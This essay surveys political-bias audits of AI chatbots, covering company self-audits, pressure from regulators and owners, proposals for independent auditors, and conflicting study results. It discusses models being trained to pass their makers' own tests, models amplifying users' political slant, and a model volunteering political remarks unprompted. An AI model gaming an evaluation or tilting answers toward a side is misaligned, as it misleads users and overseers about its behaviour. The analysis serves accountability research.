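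OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When they were biased, they mostly stated political opinions as their own, covered only one side, or amplified the user's anger. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. This result was awkward for OpenAI to publish while conservatives were accusing AI developers of left-wing bias, so its publication is some evidence of the company's candor.

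The cause of the difference is less clear. OpenAI's liberal and conservative questions aren't exact counterparts. The angry liberal question about the border describes enforcement as "racist border militarization" and mentions dying children. The angry conservative one says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. If OpenAI's writers made the liberal questions more provocative, the models could have reacted to the provocation rather than the politics. Only ten of the questions are public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check.

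OpenAI also ran its judge on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code, and only OpenAI knows what share is about politics. If the share were 5.75 percent, as in Claude's US conversations, up to one political response in 575 could be biased. That rate is still low, but it is about 17 times the published one.

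It also left out answers that rely on web search, because search uses separate systems to find and select sources. This is a big omission for elections, because OpenAI presents web search as part of how ChatGPT gives people reliable election information (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*).

### Claude and its competitors

Anthropic's test is a better argument for self-auditing because the company made it freely available. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical note that accompanies the data, explains the scoring. For each pair of prompts, the judge assigns probabilities to three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. The pair counts as even-handed if the last option gets more than half of the probability. A model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

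In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94. Anthropic described these four scores as similar. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic published the results even though two competitors ranked above its own models, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to make itself look good.

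The setup did favor Claude, however. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts, while Anthropic had recently added instructions on political balance to Claude's.

The percentage also doesn't show which party any bias favors. A model that scores 95 percent fails on about 68 of the 1,350 pairs, and it would get the same score whether those failures split evenly between the parties or all favored the Democrats. Someone should rerun the test and count how often each side got the better answer.

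Anthropic tried to show that its choice of judge didn't matter much. It had other models regrade a subsample of 250 prompts for each model, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But most pairs pass, so judges will often agree by chance. Suppose two judges each pass 90 percent of pairs at random. They would both pass 81 percent and both fail 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. Agreement of 92 percent is 10 points above that, out of a possible 18, which gives a ratio of 0.56, known as Cohen's kappa. Anthropic reported a kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

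Claude models agree with each other noticeably more than with a competitor's model. This could be harmless, but it could also mean that a Claude judge shares the blind spots of the Claude model it is grading. If so, a company that uses its own judge will miss the faults that neither model can detect.

Anthropic also publicly corrected a mistake eleven days after publication. It had reported that 28 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers acknowledged opposing views, and it raised that figure to 35 percent. The change moved the model from behind Grok 4 (34 percent) and Llama 4 (31 percent) to ahead of both. A correction that helps the company making it invites suspicion, but skeptics can rerun this measure themselves.

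### Teaching to the test

The usual objection to self-auditing is that a company can train its model to pass the company's own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are open about the shared purpose of their tests and training. OpenAI wrote that it wanted an evaluation to "test and train" its models. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for answers that fit a written list of traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

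Much of this training repairs the model, which is the reason to have the company do the audit. If a model writes funnier jokes for one party and training fixes that for every joke, users are better off. It would be bad if training fixed only the jokes in the test, but the score would look the same in both cases.

Claude's scores for even-handedness have risen. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for its predecessor, Mythos 5, which means about 23 pairs failed instead of 69. The gain came from requests for humorous stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1 percent to 2.1 percent. Three weeks later,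 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Claude Opus 5.

These numbers could reflect real improvement, training that resembles the test too closely, or both. They also aren't perfectly comparable, because earlier models' scores shift when Anthropic updates the evaluation. A Claude model still did the grading in September. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house and credits no outside tester in the section on political bias, although it does use outside evaluators for systemic risks. In April it also reported working with three outside groups on a wider review of how its models handle free expression: the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation, and The Future of Free Speech, based at Vanderbilt University.

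Defenders reply that an open test keeps the company honest because competitors can run it too. OpenAI had a strong reason to look for flaws in a test that ranked GPT-5 fifth out of six. Checking also takes little effort. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) describes how a machine-run news site tried 36 pairs of mirrored prompts of its own the day Anthropic published its October election post, though a test that small can't confirm or refute Anthropic's 99% figure.

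This is a good reply, but published prompts can end up in anyone's training data, even by accident, because developers train models on text from the web. A high score therefore proves less the longer the test circulates. The obvious remedy is to keep the scoring rules public and write new pairs of prompts for each audit.

Competitors are also a limited check on a company's models. They can test only released versions, while a company's own audit is most useful before release. They may also share the company's preference for an easy test. A shared standard would probably benefit the whole industry, as Anthropic says. But four of the six models already scored 94 percent or better in 2025, and companies will naturally be comfortable with a standard that most of their models pass.

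### What Washington can do to a company

A company that sells to the government needs its model to look neutral to the people now in office. With M-26-04 in force, the safest self-audit for a federal vendor tests hard for the faults the administration complains about and lightly for the rest. That currently tilts audits toward finding and fixing left-wing slant, though under a Democratic president it could tilt them toward right-wing slant instead.

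Some observers think this is already happening. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's November post as coming while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Bernard notes that Anthropic began its 2026 election statement by discussing political bias, and wonders whether its dispute with the administration influenced that choice. He also questions why both companies count refusals as bias, which he finds hard to explain except by conservative complaints about censorship.

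He is partly right about refusals. If a model will write a joke about one candidate and not the other, that is bias, and comparing paired prompts reveals it. Penalizing a model that refuses both requests is a choice, and it matches one party's current complaint. That doesn't prove anyone made the choice for that reason, since companies also dislike refusals because they annoy customers.

Companies don't all respond to the pressure the same way. Katie Harbath, who writes the newsletter Anchor Change, describes Anthropic as willing to risk government contracts in an industry "racing to appease the Trump administration".

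Since June 2026 the government has also had a say in whether a model is released, which gives it more power than any contract. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on June 12 after an export-control directive. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on July 1 and that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

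Although export control is separate from bias auditing, a company that needs officials' goodwill to launch its next product will hesitate to publish evidence that its model leans against their party. Publishing evidence of the opposite lean is much less risky. The pressure on a self-audit therefore depends on who holds the White House, and it can exist without any official mentioning politics.

Subpoenas give companies more reason to stay silent than to favor either party. In October, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had confirmed it was investigating possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. If the FTC also adopts its proposed theory of hidden steering, it can treat a published bias score as a statement to consumers and test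 it for deception. Private plaintiffs could quote the score as well. That should discourage companies from inflating their scores, but it could equally discourage them from publishing any score or from letting staff write a frank memo about a slant they have just found.

The pressure now comes from both parties. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar said Democrats would haul AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House. Democrats did well in November, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that voters will judge them on what they do about AI. A chief executive may now have to defend the same audit to a Republican agency and a Democratic committee. That might make the test fairer, but it might also lead the company to train its model to say as little as possible about politics and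 to design a test that rewards this.

### Owners, staff, customers and investors

An owner with strong opinions can tilt an audit toward them, and staff may know what the owner wants without being told. xAI is the obvious company to worry about, given Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa and its praise of Elon Musk. Yet Grok 4 scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test, which uses paired prompts that ask for essays and arguments on political topics. Such prompts wouldn't catch a model that brings up politics in a reply about something else, so an owner could steer users that way and still pass.

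Anthropic has political interests too. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it was giving another $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, bringing its total to $40 million. It calls the group nonpartisan and says the money can't be used to influence any candidate's election. But the company still has a position on how governments should regulate AI, and people ask Claude about regulation. An outside auditor would want to test those answers in particular, because a company may not notice when it is treating its own position as neutral.

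Staff can cause the same problem without meaning to. If most of the people writing each side's requests vote the same way, they may make the best case for one side and caricature the other. This biases the audit toward their own politics.

Customers give companies conflicting incentives. Many people enjoy agreement, so a company has a commercial reason to let its model drift toward each user's views. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, one phrase about the asker moved every model across the partisan midline. A self-audit that uses only calm, neutral questions would miss this drift. OpenAI's test does better because it penalizes a model for amplifying the user's slant.

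Investors mostly want to avoid scandal. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters asked Claude which was dirtier, a Democrat endorsing a Republican or Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator. Claude wouldn't give a definite answer, and NewsBusters' *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO* (2026) treated that as a failing. One exchange is no evidence of bias in either direction. But Anthropic trains Claude not to take sides on contested political questions, so NewsBusters was objecting to behavior that roughly meets the company's standard.

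A company in that position can defend its standard or quietly adjust the model until the loudest critic stops complaining. Investors worried about a boycott may prefer adjusting the model. Conservatives and liberals can both organize boycotts, so this pressure favors whichever side complains most effectively at the time.

Some companies avoid the problem by publishing little. Bernard found that Google's election page didn't discuss political bias, that xAI had no clear election policies, and that Meta's 2026 election statement gave no information about safeguards for its Meta AI and Llama products. The public learned of Llama 4's score of 66 percent, the worst in Anthropic's comparison, because a competitor ran the test.

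## The case for outside auditors

Anthropic competes with Meta, so readers have reason to discount the score it gave Meta's Llama 4. An outside auditor with no model to sell has less reason to want a particular result. Supporters of outside auditing disagree about how to organize it. Some want a profession that works under common rules, as accountants do. Others want many rival auditors who publish what they find and have no official standing, so that a political side would gain little by capturing any one of them.

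### An auditing profession

The fullest plan for a profession comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want private auditors, either companies or nonprofits, to check what the leading AI developers claim about safety and security, using information the developers don't publish. Many of their rules against conflicts of interest come from financial auditing:

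- The lead auditor owns no direct stake in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team discloses any stake.
- No single client supplies too much of an audit firm's income. Other fields typically draw the line at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, but AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers.
- Firms limit their other paid work, such as consulting, and keep it strictly separate from auditing.
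- People who move between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period.
- A public register shows auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.
- The fee never depends on the result.

Brundage and colleagues concede that the rule about fees isn't enough. An auditor on a flat fee still knows that the client can hire someone else next year or withhold the next model. They would prefer that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, perhaps insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend one yet because there is little evidence on these alternatives.

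The alternatives to having a company pay its own auditor suit safety audits better than audits of political bias. An insurer that covers accidents loses money if an auditor understates the risk, so it wants an accurate audit. Political bias doesn't lead to insurance claims, so insurers don't have the same incentive to measure it accurately. Paying auditors from a regulator's fund would make them independent of the company, but they would then depend on officials, who may want a partisan finding.

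The plan also includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke the credentials of bad ones. A political side that controlled it could discipline the whole profession without interfering in any individual audit. To guard against this, the plan calls for varied funding, board seats for people from outside both AI and auditing, and power for several governments to appoint and remove board members. Many Americans would object if foreign governments helped choose who decides whether a chatbot is fair to Republicans, though sharing appointments might work for safety audits.

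### What carries over to political bias

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, poor information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Political bias isn't on the list, although the paper says that people could accept its general approach while preferring a different scope.

Their rules for running a test would also work well for audits of political bias. The auditor writes down its questions, measures and pass mark before seeing any results. In the invented audit of 100 answers, the auditor would fix the list of settled facts before anyone knew which way the model leaned. The company agrees not to view, keep or train on the auditor's prompts, which addresses much of the concern that it could train the model to pass the test. The auditor confirms that the system it tested is the one customers get. The company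 can correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections go on the record. If it withholds information without a good reason, the auditor draws an unfavorable conclusion.

An outside auditor could also check a company's claims without having a theory of neutrality. For example, an auditor with access to ChatGPT's traffic could report how many of the responses in OpenAI's bias estimate were about politics, and whether the judge model had applied OpenAI's own standard consistently. Safety auditors already do similar work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read an unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

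The standard itself is harder to carry over. Brundage and colleagues admit that even safety auditors have no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to use. Bias auditors would have even less guidance, because neutrality has no agreed definition. An accredited profession would have to adopt some definition of fairness, and its members could then all make the same mistake.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors who are free of political influence, but its specific conflict-of-interest rules are mostly about money from AI companies. Under these rules, a lead auditor couldn't own shares in OpenAI but could have spent ten years working on one party's campaigns.

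Recruitment could make this worse. Only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation as of January 2026, and the plan would train academics to join them. American academics lean left on average, and conservatives would notice if most of the accredited auditors came from universities.

### Rivals without official standing

One argument for competing outside auditors is that they are harder to capture than a single official body. A party that wants to control the official score has to win over only the organization that issues it. When ten organizations publish scores, capturing one changes little, and the other nine have a reason to expose it. Outside auditors also don't need a law or an accreditation program before they can start.

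The political scientist Andrew Hall makes part of this case in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, where he compares AI models with American newspapers. In 1870 almost 90 percent of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised their tie to a party, but in the twentieth century papers began to compete on neutral facts as well as ideology. Hall thinks AI could become a healthy competition among models with different, informed views, or a media system that billionaires control. Either way, people need to know how each model leans, and he doesn't trust the companies to tell them.

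Hall and two colleagues used ratings from the public instead of a judge model. They showed a representative sample of Americans the models' answers to contested questions, asked whether each answer was slanted and in which direction, and averaged the ratings. A party would find it harder to pack a national sample than a panel of seven, though whoever runs the survey still chooses the questions.

Hall also wants outside organizations to set shared benchmarks, certify methods and verify what companies say about their models. He says they should check whether a company is clear about how it separates facts from values, but let the company decide where to draw that line. He warns against an "'expert'-driven monoculture" about what counts as truth.

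*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, called for independent organizations to monitor AI models continuously for political and other bias. Users could then make better-informed choices between models, and developers would have a reason to fix any bias the monitors found. Rozado published his prompts, the models' answers and the automated grades, so an opponent who distrusts his scoring can redo it. He also acknowledged that a different mix of methods might have ranked the models differently.

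Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, make the most developed case for monitoring. They argue that a single audit can't keep up with a chatbot for four reasons:

- Models change, and companies don't always announce it.
- Many answers disappear once the user closes the page, and nobody can later find out what a model would have said last month.
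- Companies build models into larger products with their own filters and search tools, so the same model can behave differently in two places.
- Chatbots increasingly remember their users and adapt to them.

Metaxa and Engler propose asking models the same questions every day or week for years and keeping the answers. Their own project, AI Watchman, runs weekly queries on hundreds of topics. It found signs that GPT-4.1 started refusing far more requests about Israel in August 2025, during the fighting in Gaza. A month later, while Texas legislators debated a bill to restrict abortion pills, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, and the rate returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler say these results don't prove that politics caused either change. But an auditor who tested GPT-5 once a year would almost certainly have missed the brief rise in refusals about abortion.

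A long record also makes capture harder, because the monitor picks its questions before anyone knows which issue will become controversial and can't go back to collect more convenient answers.

These proposals come from people with different politics. Rozado wants models to stay neutral on lawful questions of value that divide the parties. Metaxa and Engler call the Trump administration's order on AI bias "misguided and harmful", and doubt that neutrality serves the public when misinformation is more common on the right. Yet they all want outsiders to monitor the models continuously and publish what they find. Agreeing to keep a record of the models' answers seems easier than agreeing on how to score them.

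### What outsiders can't see or afford

Most outside auditors use the same public interfaces as everyone else. The version of a model that a company sells to programmers may lack the system prompt, search tools and memory of its chat app. An auditor who uses the app from a new account misses any slant that develops as the chatbot learns about a user. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment suggests that such a slant could be large.

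Companies can also update a model without announcing it. If the model's political lean shifts between Monday and Friday, an outsider can't tell whether the company retrained it, rewrote the system prompt or changed a filter. Brundage and colleagues propose tying each audit result to a particular version and setup, and withdrawing or downgrading the result after any important change. This works well if the company warns the auditor of changes, but a volunteer with an ordinary account can't require it to.

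Monitoring is expensive because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Metaxa and Engler found that an auditor should repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. A monitor that asked six models about each of 200 topics 20 times a week would collect 24,000 answers a week, or about 1.25 million a year. Using paired prompts would double that, and testing in a second language would double it again.

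Somebody has to pay for all this, and every likely source of money has an interest:

- AI companies could offer free or discounted access, and Metaxa and Engler encourage them to. A company that gives an auditor credits can also stop giving them after a bad report.
- The federal government could pay through the National Science Foundation. Metaxa and Engler hope that "a future presidential administration" will do so, which suggests how easily the money could come and go with elections.
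- Donors to think tanks often care about politics, and may lose interest in an auditor who keeps finding that the other side is right.

Having several funders helps if the auditor could keep operating without any one of them. Disclosing financial ties also helps readers judge an audit. Hall, for example, states that he is a paid adviser to Meta and to the crypto arm of the venture firm a16z on unrelated matters.

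Rival auditors can also be less independent of each other than they look. Rozado used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to grade answers for two of his four measures, while also testing OpenAI models. If five auditors with different funders all use the same judge model, its grading errors will affect all five audits.

Companies can also obstruct an unwelcome auditor. They may suspend the auditor's account for breaking terms of service written to prevent misuse, or threaten to sue. Brundage's group, like Metaxa and Engler, wants legal protection for auditors who act in good faith.

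### Stanford and NewsGuard

Outside raters in neighboring fields have already come under heavy political pressure. House Republicans attacked the work of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of social media, including false claims about elections. In May 2023 America First Legal, a conservative group, filed a class action against the observatory and several other organizations over what the group called a "mass-surveillance and censorship program".

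In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford was winding down the Observatory. Its founding director had left, the university hadn't renewed its research director's contract, and the team of eight would do no more research on elections. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, responded, "Free speech wins again!"

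Stanford disputed this account in its *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)*, saying that it had not shut the Observatory down because of outside pressure and that the founding grants would soon run out. It also said it was deeply concerned about the lawsuits and congressional investigations. Jordan welcomed the outcome in his post, but that doesn't show he caused it. Still, both explanations could be true, since donors may hesitate to fund a team that is busy answering subpoenas.

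The election research ended before the lawsuit did. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in 2026, after more than three years, by which time many of the researchers had cut back their work or changed jobs. Renée DiResta, the former research director and one of the defendants, complained in *happy july 4 we beat stephen miller in court* that her opponents had "a virtually unlimited war chest." She is not a neutral witness, but the length of the case supports her point. Rival auditors will mostly be small, and those too small to be worth capturing may also be unable to survive a lawsuit.

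The company NewsGuard rates news outlets for reliability on a 100-point scale. It sells the ratings to advertisers and, since 2023, has also offered them to AI companies, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026). NewsGuard also tests chatbots, so it can have commercial ties to the firms it grades. Separating auditing from other paid work is meant to prevent such ties.

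Conservatives say NewsGuard's ratings are biased against them and that advertisers used the ratings to boycott conservative outlets. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who went on to chair the FTC, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts". In May 2025 the FTC demanded records covering almost everything the company had done since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. It sued the FTC in February 2026. FIRE (2026), the free-speech group representing NewsGuard, said the ratings are journalism protected by the First Amendment. The FTC called NewsGuard's accusations "untethered from both law and fact" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

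The FTC dropped its demand in April, after it reached settlements with three large advertising agencies over alleged collusion. Under the settlements, the agencies can't direct advertisers' spending according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks. An earlier order imposed similar terms on a fourth agency, Omnicom, as a condition of its merger. The FTC has a reasonable argument that competitors shouldn't agree on which outlets to deny advertising. But the terms also stop each agency from using NewsGuard's ratings on its own initiative, and agencies are natural customers for those ratings.

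A judge refused to block the FTC, finding that NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in October 2026 about how the FTC had harmed the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

Whoever wins, the case shows that a government can hurt an outside rater by making it harder for customers to use its ratings, even without interfering with its staff or methods. An administration that disliked a bias auditor could try the same thing in federal contracting by refusing to accept that auditor's reports from vendors.

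### Whether rivals correct one another

The dispute over NewsGuard also shows that a rival rater may not settle whether ratings are biased. In *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, Vazquez (2023) audited NewsGuard's ratings for the conservative watchdog NewsBusters and found that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. He took the gap as proof of bias, but it would also appear if the liberal outlets in the sample were more reliable, and the gap alone can't show which explanation is right. Conservatives could cite the audit and NewsGuard could cite its published criteria without either having to change its mind.

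Rival auditors can correct each other's methods, not just offer competing opinions, when they can rerun each other's tests. Törnberg and Schimmel showed a weakness in the questionnaires that many earlier auditors had used, and anyone can check this by adding their phrase describing the asker to a prompt. Rozado's published data allow similar checks.

Even if competing auditors are honest, partisans will be able to pick the results they like. Rozado ranked an early Grok as the second least biased of 20 chatbots and two Gemini models as the most biased. Months later, the people Hall surveyed saw the most slant in Grok and the least in Gemini. The studies used different models and methods, so they could both be right, but admirers and critics of Elon Musk can each cite a real study that supports their view.

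This problem grows with the number of auditors. Suppose a model has no political lean, and honest auditors' results scatter around zero, with about two-thirds within 5 points.

| Number of honest auditors (invented figures) | Typical error of their average | Most extreme result on each side, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 9.3 points |

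With 20 auditors, a reader who averages their results gets very close to the truth. But either party can cite only the audit that suits it best and claim that the model leans about 9 points against it. Adding auditors therefore helps people who look at all the results, but it also gives anyone who cites selectively more extreme results to choose from.

One remedy is to publish a running average of audit results, as newspapers do with election polls, though a party could try to move the average by funding its own auditors. If ten honest auditors report an average lean of zero and five funded by the party each report 15 points, the overall average becomes 5 points. Using the median, the middle result, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

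The average therefore needs rules about whose results count. The rules could require every auditor to register its method in advance, publish its prompts and answers, and name its funders. These requirements come from the plan for a profession, and they give partisans a reason to capture whoever enforces them. The enforcer would still have less power than an official auditor, because anyone who suspected the average was rigged could use the published answers to calculate a different one.

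## Whether a neutral measure of bias exists

Customers can trust a shop's scales without knowing the shopkeeper's politics because they can weigh the goods again elsewhere. If political bias had a measure like that, a party would gain little by capturing an auditor, since a rival could repeat the test and expose a false result. The more an audit depends on judgment, the more it matters who appoints the auditor, who writes the charter and who pays.

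Outside researchers have audited many of the same models by four main standards: a model's position on a political questionnaire, the slant readers perceive in its answers, whether an answer includes both sides, and how far its positions are from those of real parties. The results often conflict, even though nobody seems to have cheated.

### Questionnaires and the supposed asker

The simplest way to measure a model's political bias is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models three such questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses. One was the Political Compass Test, which asks whether people agree with 62 statements. Another was a 25-question quiz from the Pew Research Center that sorts Americans into political types. The third was a set of 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, for which the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans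 had answered. All six models leaned left on all three. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties.

Then they added a sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. When the sentence instead identified the speaker as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85 and 93 percent.

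Törnberg and Schimmel think the effect is lopsided because the models already infer that the asker leans left. When prompted to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of answers. On the 30 most partisan questions, they picked the Democratic answer as the one the unnamed asker wanted in 75 percent of cases, not far below the 87 percent for a declared progressive.

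The added sentence could also work as an instruction, if a model takes "as a conservative Republican" to mean that it should answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift, but not all of it, since the models expected a Democratic answer to be welcome even when nobody had mentioned a party. They also couldn't find a perfectly neutral asker to use as a baseline. Presenting the asker as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers slightly to the right, less than a tenth as far as presenting the asker as a conservative did.

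The left lean under the usual prompt is therefore real, but its size depends on who appears to be asking. An auditor who wanted the opposite finding could get it from most of these models by adding one sentence to the prompt.

The effect seems much smaller in ordinary use. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. The audit put the same election questions to ChatGPT through each account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two judge models from different companies, neither given the memory setting, scored each answer from −3 (strongest slant toward the Democrats) to +3 (strongest slant toward the Republicans). In the preliminary results, memory moved answers toward the user's own party, but the added difference was only about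 0.1 points.

An average can hide bad cases. For one Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, the judges rated ChatGPT's answer 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3.

Questionnaires have other problems besides who is asking. Of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 as right-leaning and 20 as left-leaning. Someone who agreed with every statement would score (36 − 20) / 62, or about 0.26, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The models still leaned left, so the test probably understates their lean if they tend to agree with whatever they read. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that wording, language and answer format could each change a model's position. It concluded that running a questionnaire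 once isn't enough.

### Same models, different verdicts

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models from eight companies to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Republicans saw more of it, so the finding is hard to dismiss as one party's complaint. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second.

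The Washington Post used the same questions but applied a different standard. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked each model to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter checked whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left's side in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in 57 percent.

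The thirty-word limit left very little room for two sides of an argument. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. But every model had the same limit, and Gemini still gave both sides. It did so even when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, which counts as balance under the Post's standard. No other model offered an argument for conquest.

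A Swedish study that used longer texts got a very different result for OpenAI. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. They asked six models for neutral, favorable and unfavorable versions of each text, for a total of 148,302 requests. When asked for neutral versions, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, far more than any other model, while Grok did so on nine.

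They then scored each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against) and averaged the scores. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. Its score was (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. A model could score zero by writing 74 balanced texts or by writing 37 wholly in favor and 37 wholly against, but in the second case a user who asks once would see only one side's arguments.

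Last, Bruinsma and colleagues compared each model with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant.

The voter guides score every party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each issue, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would score 0 throughout, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. On this measure, the model would always come out nearest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party believed.

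Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) singled out Grok as the exception. Yet measured by distance from the parties, Grok was fairly central, almost exactly as far from the Social Democrats as from the center-right Moderates. It stood out on particular issues, such as migration, crime and gender. A habit of agreeing with every proposal can't explain the pattern, because on gender Grok opposed adding a third legal category but strongly supported repealing the existing law.

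The most dramatic figures came from an October 2026 test in which the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time and OpenAI's model picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time.

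Those percentages leave out refusals. In the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) found in Convovo's published data that each model gave 1,437 answers about 479 races. OpenAI's model refused 313 times and Grok 375. When refusals are counted, OpenAI's Democratic picks fall from 97 percent of answers to 75 percent, and Grok's Republican picks fall from 92 percent to 66 percent.

When Convovo switched off web search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races (92 percent). Convovo also found that the consumer apps refused the original question. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

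| Audit and standard | OpenAI's models | Google's models | xAI's Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, 2025: slant that readers perceive | Most left-leaning | Least slanted | Second most left-leaning |
| Washington Post, June 2026: both sides in 30 words | 80% left only | Over 90% both sides | More left-only answers than right-only |
| Swedish study, summer 2026: share of balanced texts | Mostly balanced on 77 of 107 issues | Mostly balanced on 43 | Mostly balanced on 9 |
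| Convovo, October 2026: forced choice of candidate | 97% Democratic | Not tested | 92% Republican |

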